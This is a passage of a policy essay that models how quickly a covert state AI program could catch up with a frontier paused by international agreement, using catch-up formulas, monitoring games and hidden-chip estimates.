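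A program also has to use compute on every task it runs, whereas it trains a model only once. If it gives each task 100 times as much compute, the same chips complete a hundredth as many tasks. That might be acceptable for a few very valuable problems, such as finding a better training algorithm, but not for a large automated workforce. The compute needed for a given result falls as methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly 3-fold yearly decline to algorithms, and at that rate a program could do nine times as much reasoning per task after two years with the same chips.

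Barnett warns that governments may have to monitor how models are run if extra compute can raise their capabilities to dangerous levels. He adds that raising them that far may only be feasible on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists, but not about a covert program, which has a large cluster that nobody monitors.

However, everybody with access to the frozen model can use this route. Running existing models stays legal under MIRI's draft, and law-abiding countries would have far more chips for it. A covert program that runs the frozen model for longer on each problem could clear the absolute bar on some task, but it would hardly gain a lead over rivals doing the same on a larger scale. To lead this way, it would have to use the model for work that lawful users are not allowed to do.

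### When the frozen model can do AI research

AI research is the most important example of such work. A frontier model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Barnett considers this gap especially important for models that can automate AI research, because they could drive rapid progress in algorithms without any large training run. A program that had just caught up would then have the means to go further.

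If one copy of the model needs eight chips, a program that used 10,000 H100s to catch up could run 1,250 copies at once, and each copy could probably work on several problems in parallel. If the copies were as good as the best human researchers, the program would have solved its recruitment problem. Restrictions on human researchers would also become much less effective, as Barnett points out.

In the two-stretch formula, automated research raises b. If methods beyond the frontier would otherwise improve 1.5-fold a year (b = 1.5), reaching m = 10 takes 5.7 years. Doubling the speed of research raises b to 2.25 and halves the time to 2.8 years. A tenfold speedup would cut it to about seven months. The second stretch could then be shorter than the first, so reaching the frontier would be harder than moving past it.

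It is uncertain how close current models are to this point, but they already seem to be speeding up research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

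The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the speedup would be evidence about post-training and only weak evidence about automated research.

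Direct tests of research ability are more persuasive, although most come from AI companies. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now clearly outperform humans given the same time at speeding up AI training. In an open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. IFP considers the evidence stronger for software engineering than for research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

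IFP notes that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the current rate, and that in August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration.

For a covert program, the strongest reply is that experiments still take compute, however fast AI researchers write code and propose ideas. The AI researchers also run on the same chips as the experiments, so running more copies leaves fewer chips for experiments. If the program splits its 10,000 H100s equally between the two, it can run 625 copies of the model and has about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for experiments. That is enough for about 60 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, the size Barnett's trend implies for the median innovation of 2028.

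The reply is weaker if small experiments are informative. The same compute budget is enough for about 60,000 tests of 10²¹ FLOP, and a model with excellent judgment might learn enough from those to choose a few large tests well. The model could also work on improvements that need less experimental compute, such as faster code for the chips or better training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic can run far more experiments than a covert program could, so a covert program might hit a bottleneck much earlier.

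Plan A's pause would begin only after AI can automate AI research. MIRI's drafters want to stop before that, but even a pause that began now might be too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

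## A model of how long a secret program needs to reach a paused leader

The catch-up formula assumes a steady rate of improvement, but copying helps less as the gap closes. Gan includes that slowdown in a model of two rival countries, a leader that pauses and a follower that is six months behind and may secretly continue. The model calculates how many months the follower needs to catch up, which is also how long the leader has to notice and respond.

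### Own research and diffusion

The model measures capability on an index that is 0 at the Automated Coder, a system that automates machine learning engineering, and 1 at TED-AI. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. In the main example, the pause begins when the leader reaches 0.

Let G be the gap between the two countries on this index. Each month the follower advances by

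r + δG

where r is progress from its own research and δ is the share of the gap it closes by diffusion, which in practice means published methods, distillation and other copying. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

dG/dt = −r − δG

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + r/δ) × e^(−δt) − r/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Writing u for δG₀/r, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, this happens after

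t = ln(1 + u)/δ

Before the halt, a follower that kept pace with the leader was G₀/(r + δG₀) months behind, the time it would need to cover the gap at its speed then. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. With no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind draws level in six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on copying.

A six-month lag takes 12 months to close if u is about 3.9, meaning that copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower at first closes a sixth of the original gap each month, about 13 percentage points by copying and 3 by its own research. After six months it has closed 69 percent of the gap, but copying now contributes only about 4 points a month and is still declining, so the last 31 percent takes another six months.

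### Why a later start means a shorter wait

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up over time. Better models help more with research, so the same compute yields ten times as much progress at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. Research capacity also grows with installed compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months in both countries, even during the pause. With a research elasticity of one half, research capacity doubles every year. When Gan fits this version to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

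If both countries comply for a year before the follower starts to cheat, the gap stays the same, but the follower's own research is now twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years of compliance, its research is four times as fast and it catches up in 5.7 months. The catch-up time shrinks by a smaller factor than research speeds up because much of the early progress still comes from copying, which hasn't become any faster.

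So two countries can keep to a pause, and the visible gap between their best models can stay the same, while the time available to respond to cheating halves. The clock in the title of Gan's paper refers to this response time.

The follower can overtake the leader only if the leader nearly stops. At full speed, the leader uses half its compute for capability research. In this calibration, it needs only about 0.86 percent of its compute for that research to stay ahead indefinitely. But at that pace the lead shrinks to almost nothing, which leaves almost no time to respond if the leader later wants to halt completely.

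### The response window and the cost of deterrence

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips that enforce agreed rules by themselves, contains a similar but simpler model. In it, an agreement's stability depends on how much defecting first improves a country's chances of winning the race. If chips enforce the agreement, the other country may need extra time to disable the restrictions on its own chips, and the defector can use that time to extend its lead.

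A fixed detection deadline for inspectors doesn't work, because the time they have to catch a secret advance shrinks as the pause goes on. Detection within ten months is fast enough if the follower begins at the start of the pause, but too slow if it begins at month 12.

To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance. If only one advances, it gets all the control. A catastrophe destroys both values, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

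| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time will restart, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery within the window, cheating and complying pay the same when

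3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5

which gives a p of about 32 percent.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of n findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−nw), which reaches 32 percent when nw is 0.383. The required rate is therefore 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles it.

Monitoring costs each country 27n. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for an n above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet at the critical window:

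w = 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept that much monitoring.

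A 32 percent chance of discovery offers little protection, since a follower that cheats still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, a 50 percent chance of discovery within the window would cost each country about 1.56, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The agreement would deter a government that weighs expected payoffs as Gan assumes, but it would do little to deter one that is more reckless or is overconfident about hiding its program.

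### What changes the date

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
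| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

The result for half-price monitoring is the limit of what the game covers. After month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, the follower could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Equal safety research doesn't slow the follower, but it helps by making cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable.

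The window is much shorter when the follower has more hardware. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it makes up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement would become possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months. At the original cost, the leader would need an 11.6-month lead over this follower for an agreement to be worth starting.

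### Passing the frontier and still losing the race

If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds, the follower catches up at month 12. From then on it has nothing to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the speed the leader could reach at the same capability and date. Gan's parameters imply that by month 36 the follower is about a fifth of the way from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. The leader could have covered that distance in the first ten months at full speed.

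When the pause ends, the leader has 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, and eight times the research capacity. With the same parameters, the leader passes the follower within two months. It reaches TED-AI at month 39.6, while the follower on its own would have reached it at about month 48.

In this example, the follower takes a year to catch up, and another two years of secret work produce a lead worth about ten months. The example assumes a severe slowdown past the frontier, with b far below a. The follower stays ahead of the frozen model for about 26 months but still doesn't reach TED-AI first.

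Gan acknowledges that the clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a country can use it before either side reaches TED-AI. If only reaching TED-AI first matters, the follower's cheating isn't decisive in this calibration. Two years with the world's best AI could well be worth a great deal, for instance in cyber operations, but the model doesn't estimate that value. The follower's AI might also clear the absolute bar, regardless of who reaches TED-AI first.

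The leader's recovery depends on a large advantage in research. Two countries with the same capability and compute would have no such advantage, and each could surpass the frozen model as soon as it started to cheat. For this case Gan asks how long a secret program takes to make as much progress as the leader would have made in its first Δ months at full speed. If it begins d months into the pause, and research capacity grows at a monthly rate γ, the answer is

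t = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

For a lead worth 12 months, the program needs 12 months if it starts immediately, 7.0 months if it starts after one year, and 3.9 months if it starts after two. If such a lead is decisive, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is already decisive, cooperation never starts.

This also affects the main example, where the follower's window shrinks but the leader's stays fixed at 12 months. The leader's chips also multiply during the pause, so it could cheat faster later. If a 12-month advance by the leader is decisive and the leader's window shrinks accordingly, the date again moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

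### Inputs taken from a scenario

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The estimated lead is reasonably consistent with measurements. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Decoder reports that a US government test in 2026 placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model from eight months earlier.

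The second estimate is a judgment, since no leader has ever paused and the value could not be measured. It also determines how much the follower seems to depend on copying. With a 12-month catch-up time and the constant-speed formula, lags of 4, 6 and 8 months imply that copying supplies 94, 80 and 58 percent of progress. A two-month error in the lag therefore changes the implied share by 14 to 22 percentage points.

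Gan's follower may also be too weak to represent China. Its own research runs at the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. In Plan A, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal. With an elasticity of one half, China's research would be about 32 percent as fast as American research if its researchers were equally productive. Two of Gan's variants are close to this figure. A follower with 27 percent of the leader's research capacity catches up in 9.1 months, and cooperation ends at month 8.0. A follower with 42 percent catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation ends at month 2.5.

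The payoffs have even less support. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the probabilities of catastrophe are also illustrative. These probabilities are much lower than in the scenario used for calibration, where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Using that figure raises the risk from a race between the two countries to 80 percent. A country that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart development would not be credible, and monitoring would not deter cheating.

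Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development has only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less and cooperation ends at month 0.1. Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months moves the original date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

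I therefore put little weight on month 18.9. I find it more plausible that the response window shrinks during a pause, though that depends on whether the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

### How fast compute would grow

Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects growth to slow as projects get larger, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using its product.

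Plan A's own figures for compute growth during the pause are much lower. Forethought reports that compute in the scenario grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the whole pause. If compute grows about 1.6-fold a year and everything else in Gan's equation is unchanged, the catch-up time would be about 14 months at the start and 7.3 months after five years, staying above the critical 6.89 months for the whole pause. With twofold growth, it would fall to that level after about three and a half years.

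Those dates don't apply directly to Plan A, which pauses at TED-AI instead of the Automated Coder. The follower would have much better models to help with its research. Research may also respond more strongly to compute than Gan assumes. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast, whereas an elasticity of one half would make it about three times as fast.

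The AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of capability research "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Forethought suggests banning new chips and chip factories instead, then letting capability rise slowly through better software. That would leave much less hardware for a country that broke the agreement, though software would be more likely to leak to covert programs.

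### A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips

Growth in Gan's model comes from chips that a country installs openly while it complies. A hidden program cut off from new chips can't use them, so its hardware stays the same or shrinks as chips fail. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, the Plan A team likewise expects a covert project on smuggled chips to fall behind open projects.

Gan tests a milder case, in which the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, and the initial catch-up time rises from 12 to 13.3 months. Removing the growth completely, with the rest of the calibration unchanged, raises it to about 15.1 months. The catch-up time then no longer shrinks during the pause, so a program that starts three years in takes as long as one that starts on the first day. Halving the rate of copying raises the initial catch-up time almost as much, to 14.9 months.

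A hidden program would also have only part of its country's compute. With a tenth of the follower's chips and an elasticity of one half, its own research would run at about 32 percent of the speed in the example, and it would need about 24 months. With a hundredth of the chips, it would need about 35 months.

Those two figures are probably too low, because diffusion in Gan's equation requires no compute. In the equation, a program with no chips would close nine tenths of the gap in under 22 months. Diffusion without compute is a reasonable assumption for knowledge and perhaps for stolen weights, but not for distillation or methods that depend on scale, so δ should be lower for a small program.

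Better software could restore some of the lost growth, at least if researchers elsewhere keep publishing their results. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms.

If new methods reduce the compute needed for experiments by the same factor as for training, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency has the same effect as a threefold yearly increase in chips. With an elasticity of one half, it raises research capacity by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table applies this to Gan's equation for a program with all of the follower's original chips.

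| Yearly growth in effective research compute | Catch-up time, starting at once | Starting after 1 year | Starting after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, as in Gan's main example | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 3-fold | 12.5 months | 9.6 months | 7.1 months |
| 1.5-fold | 14.0 months | 12.7 months | 11.5 months |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |

If efficiency keeps tripling each year, freezing the hidden program's hardware delays the critical window only from month 18.9 to about month 25. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the response window would still be well above the critical level after two years. The calculation may double-count some progress, because the diffusion term already includes methods copied from the leader. It also assumes the program can use every published improvement on its own hardware.

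Forethought points out that published algorithms could also help a secret program. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms even when the governing consortium considers them too dangerous to use. A program that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. Its capability would then jump at the start, which Gan's equation doesn't include, and the response window could be shorter than any figure in the table.

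## Plan A's estimate for a small hidden project

Gan's follower can use all of its country's chips, and the country keeps installing more. The AI Futures Project modeled a much smaller covert program for Plan A, one that hides some chips before the agreement begins and adds none later. This is the most detailed published estimate of what such a program could achieve. Brendan Halstead led the modeling, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario. The full model is in a supplement to the scenario, but most of the figures below come from the authors' summaries in posts and comments.

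### How many chips stay hidden

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that the scenario itself uses a slightly different figure, with each side confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that owners can declare.

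The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5 percent would be 3 million. A single secret program would probably have much less than that, because some of the missing chips are out of service and smugglers sold others to buyers they didn't record. The supplement's estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post, is that a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e.

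In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the program has only about 500,000 H100e. One author notes that the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for detection, which may explain the difference.

Half a million H100e could still train the example frozen model of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days. But in the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research by 2029, so the covert program has only 0.5 percent of the research compute.

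### How far the program gets

Alexander reports that the program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader inferred from the cheating branch that the program would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) in about 2044. The authors defended the slow pace and did not correct the dates.

On those dates, the covert program would match the frozen frontier in 2043, eight years after the 2035 pause and three years after lawful development resumed. It would never lead, because lawful developers would already have built superintelligence in 2040. Its secret TED-AI would still be dangerous by Barnett's definition, so the program would meet the absolute bar, but very late.

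In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gives the secret program about a 10 percent chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. The same comment gives a much higher chance, about 50 percent, that the deal dissolves or degrades badly by then.

Plan A puts a covert program's chance of victory at less than 10 percent and concludes that China would have no reason to try. That doesn't quite follow, because a 10 percent chance is worth taking if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing the deal and cheating even if the program failed. But signing alone would slow America. Cheating would add a small chance of winning, at the risk of ending the slowdown if the Americans found out.

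### Why a year's work might take more than ten

A reader raised the main objection to the estimate in the comments when the scenario appeared. The pause is fully in place in early 2030. Plan A estimates that superintelligence would have arrived in early 2031 if the United States had raced ahead instead. The pause therefore begins about a year short of superintelligence, and nearly all algorithms are public from then on. The reader asked why a covert program would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The reader also asked why the program starts below TED-AI at all, when TED-AI later becomes a mainstream technology.

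The team thinks a covert program would find it very hard to use the lawful models for AI research undetected, because those models stay in monitored data centers.

On the first point, the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert program has far less of it. Plan A also favors larger training runs over new algorithms, so there are fewer new algorithms that could leak.

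It helps to look at what happens in that final year. In Hamamoto's summary of the race, called Plan D, AI speeds up software research enormously:

| Date in Plan D | Most advanced AI | Research speed compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automated Coder | 5 times |
| Mid-2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Late 2030 | TED-AI | 250 times |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000 times |
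| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times |

One month at 2,000 times the speed of 2026 equals about 170 years of research at the 2026 pace. Whether or not those numbers are realistic, the "year" in the objection is for companies with around 100 million H100e to run AI researchers and their experiments. A program with a small fraction of that hardware would take longer, so the reply is right about the direction of the effect.

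The remaining distance may also be closer to two years than one, because governments halt new training during 2029, before the Automated Coder would have appeared. A two-year distance would double every wait in the calculation below.

### How much longer it would take

The following calculation is an illustration, not part of the AI Futures Project's model. If the research elasticity is ε, a program with 1/n of the leaders' research compute needs n^ε years to do the research they do in one year. For a program with 0.5 percent of the leaders' compute, n is 200.

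The earlier evidence is consistent with a wide range of values for ε. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the research compute makes the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times slower. That implies an ε of about 0.78, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.90.

The last column of the table uses a different comparison. The team member who gave the 10 percent odds also said that a covert program would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

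| Research elasticity | Wait with 200 times less compute | Wait with 30 times less |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1/2 | 14 years | 5 years |
| 0.54 (low end of the team's interval) | 18 years | 6 years |
| 0.78 (the team's best guess) | 62 years | 14 years |
| 0.90 (high end) | 120 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 30 years |

So the program could take more than ten years to do one year's work, but it could also take two years. If ε is one quarter, the program would have superintelligence well before 2040.

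The choice of comparison matters about as much as ε. The 200-fold figure treats all the world's AI research as one project, although competing companies duplicate much of each other's work. The 30-fold figure seems closer to the gap the program would have to make up. With the team's best guess for ε, it gives 14 years, the same as the time from 2030 to 2044 in the scenario. The match is probably partly luck, since the full model includes more factors, but it suggests that the long wait follows from the team's view of compute.

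To finish within the ten years from 2030 to 2040, the program needs an ε below about 0.43 in the first comparison or 0.68 in the second. The second value is well inside the team's interval. On this calculation alone, the program's chances would look better than 10 percent, but the 10 percent is the chance that it both finishes and stays undetected for the whole period.

The amount of hidden hardware is another weak point in the estimate. If the 30-fold figure refers to the branch's 500,000 H100e, a program with the supplement's median of 1.5 million H100e would be only ten times behind, and the wait would fall from 14 years to six at the team's best guess for ε.

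The AI Futures Project says that many people on its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that substantial uncertainty remains. It attributes most of its uncertainty about the effect of compute cuts to not knowing how fast software is improving now, and thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot.

### What the calculation leaves out

Leaked algorithms would shorten the wait. If published research supplied half of the progress the program needs, the wait would fall from 14 years to seven, because the program would have to do only the other half itself. If others published more slowly than that, the program would have to wait for them or make up the difference with its own research. Plan A's rough guess is that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, but the plan is also meant to keep that progress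 small.

The scenario gives an example of how this could go wrong. A company thinks it may be able to build an AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the breakthrough, which the AI Futures Project calls "a huge gift" to any covert programs.

The calculation treats research by AI only indirectly. If having less compute slows the program by the same factor at every level of capability, the whole project takes longer by that factor, however much AI accelerates research along the way. But the factor could grow once AI does the research, because a shortage of chips would then limit the supply of researchers as well as experiments, whereas a program with few chips can still have good human researchers. That may be why the team's estimate of ε for the intelligence explosion is well above one half. It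 would also mean that a low ε measured on human researchers underestimates how much a shortage of chips slows a covert program near the end of its work.

Hardware failures would also slow the program. In the discussion of the scenario, a reader suggested that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If half of the program's remaining chips failed every five years and it couldn't replace them, a project with 200 times less compute and an ε of one half would take more than 50 years instead of 14. With 30 times less compute and an ε of 0.78, it would never finish, because the chips would wear out after about two thirds of the work. The failure rate is one reader's impression, chips run gently might last longer, and better methods could offset some of the losses, but 14 years is still a long time to depend on the same hardware.

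Theft of model weights could overturn the estimate. In Plan D, the step from TED-AI to superintelligence takes about a quarter of a year. Suppose the covert program steals a TED-AI model in 2035, when the frontier freezes. If it takes 14 times as long as the leaders, it would complete that step in about three and a half years and have superintelligence in 2038 or 2039. This is the clearest case considered here of a small program passing the frozen frontier while its rivals are still paused. In its follow-up post, the AI Futures Project lists as unresolved whether governments could tell early on that they can prevent weight theft, and asks for better ways to bound what a program could gain from distillation. The scenario assumes that governments become confident in their defenses by January 2030, but they could extend the initial pause if they did not.

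The program could also discover a far more efficient kind of AI. One reader argued that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second, roughly what a single H100 supplies, so 1.5 million H100e might be plenty for an AI designed like a brain. A team member replied that sudden breakthroughs using far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that people have long thought about brainlike designs without success. The team member would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on such designs under Plan A.

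Plan A may create at least one such reason, because it deploys millions or even billions of expert-level AIs from the mid-2030s. Regulators would control what research those AIs do, but there is no historical base rate for discovery with that much talent. The comparison with the brain shows that low compute needs are physically possible, but it is very weak evidence about how long it would take to find the right design.

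The odds also depend on detection improving over time. Plan A says that by 2040 governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert program exists, thanks to lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditing. Even without those tools, it says a program of that size would very likely be caught, though with less confidence. One author gives such lie detectors only about a two-thirds chance of working during a pause at TED-AI.

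### If governments dismantled chip production instead

In the same discussion, another reader proposed that the United States, China and their allies stop AI by destroying many of their GPUs, closing the chip factories and scrapping the machines that make advanced chips. The reader estimated that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

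Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with covert programs. A program with 100,000 hidden GPUs might gain a large strategic advantage in a world without chip production, whereas under Plan A it wouldn't gain much of one. He imagined such a program in 2040, after negotiations over a safe restart have dragged on for years. It has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research, with superintelligence likely a few years after that.

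The difference is mostly in what the program's rivals have. By 2034 in Plan A, the world has 60 billion H100e, so a program with 100,000 would have 1/600,000 of the total. Lawful developers also reach TED-AI in 2035. If governments instead dismantle chip production and stop development, the program's target stays fixed and its rivals' hardware shrinks, so even slow progress can produce a lead.

Kokotajlo's numbers correspond to efficiency growing 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, which fits the slower cases considered earlier for progress past the frontier. They are harder to reconcile with his team's estimate for Plan A. The program he describes has a fifth of the hardware and no public research to copy, yet it seems to reach superintelligence only a few years later than the program in Plan A. He was sketching a possibility, not reporting a model result, and he said it wasn't obvious to him which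 plan would be safer.

The reader who proposed dismantling was less worried. That reader thought espionage was more than 70 percent likely to expose a covert program, and that countries that had already destroyed their own chip industries would then bomb it. A program that did build a smarter AI would still have to turn it into power. In a world with few chips or robots, it would need to build new factories and data centers, which other countries would notice. Under Plan A, it might take over a few percent of the enormous computing and robot industries that would already exist.

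That last argument seems right if the AI needs a large industrial base, but much weaker if it can do decisive damage through hacking or biological weapons. The reader also expected both governments to be too frightened of AI to start a covert program. Another participant replied that countries that afraid of AI would agree on a lower capability limit, and each would still gain by secretly going a little above it.

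## Whether freezing the frontier lowers the bar

A program with one percent of the leaders' compute has little hope of overtaking them while they keep training bigger models. If they stop, it has a fixed target and can wait for better methods. Whether a pause makes cheating easier depends on what the leaders would have built otherwise and on which of the three bars the program is trying to clear.

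### What happens when nobody stops

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the effects of falling training costs without a pause. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. A developer with a constant budget, including the biggest spenders, also gets a better model each year, which is the performance effect.

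The paper's example involves a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Initially, none can train a model with some dangerous capability X. The big spender gets X first, then the moderate company, and eventually the individual. But by the time the moderate company has X, the big spender has a more dangerous capability, Y, so the order stays the same even as everyone improves. In practice, the gap has tended to widen, because the largest companies have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their best methods private.

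Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending beyond that point achieves almost nothing, so smaller developers can catch up. A pause creates a similar ceiling by agreement. The performance effect stops for everyone who complies, while the access effect continues. Unlike a natural ceiling, an agreed one doesn't stop developers who violate it, so a covert program can catch up with the compliant developers and then surpass them.

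### One program with and without a pause

The table covers a program that can put a hundredth of the best current model's training compute into a single run and never gets more chips. For an open race, the table assumes that efficiency grows tenfold a year and the leader's training runs grow fourfold, about the recent growth rate of OpenAI's total computing power. In a pause, the leader's runs stop growing and methods improve more slowly. The table assumes that efficiency then grows threefold a year if researchers keep publishing, and 1.5-fold if the pause restricts research. These rates are guesses, and the table also assumes that the program gets every new method immediately.

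| The program... | No pause | Pause, research published | Pause, research restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the leader's best model | Never | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| has a better model than any rival | Never | Soon after 4.2 years | Soon after 11.4 years |
| matches the model that was best at the start | 2 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| reaches ten times that model's effective compute | 3 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

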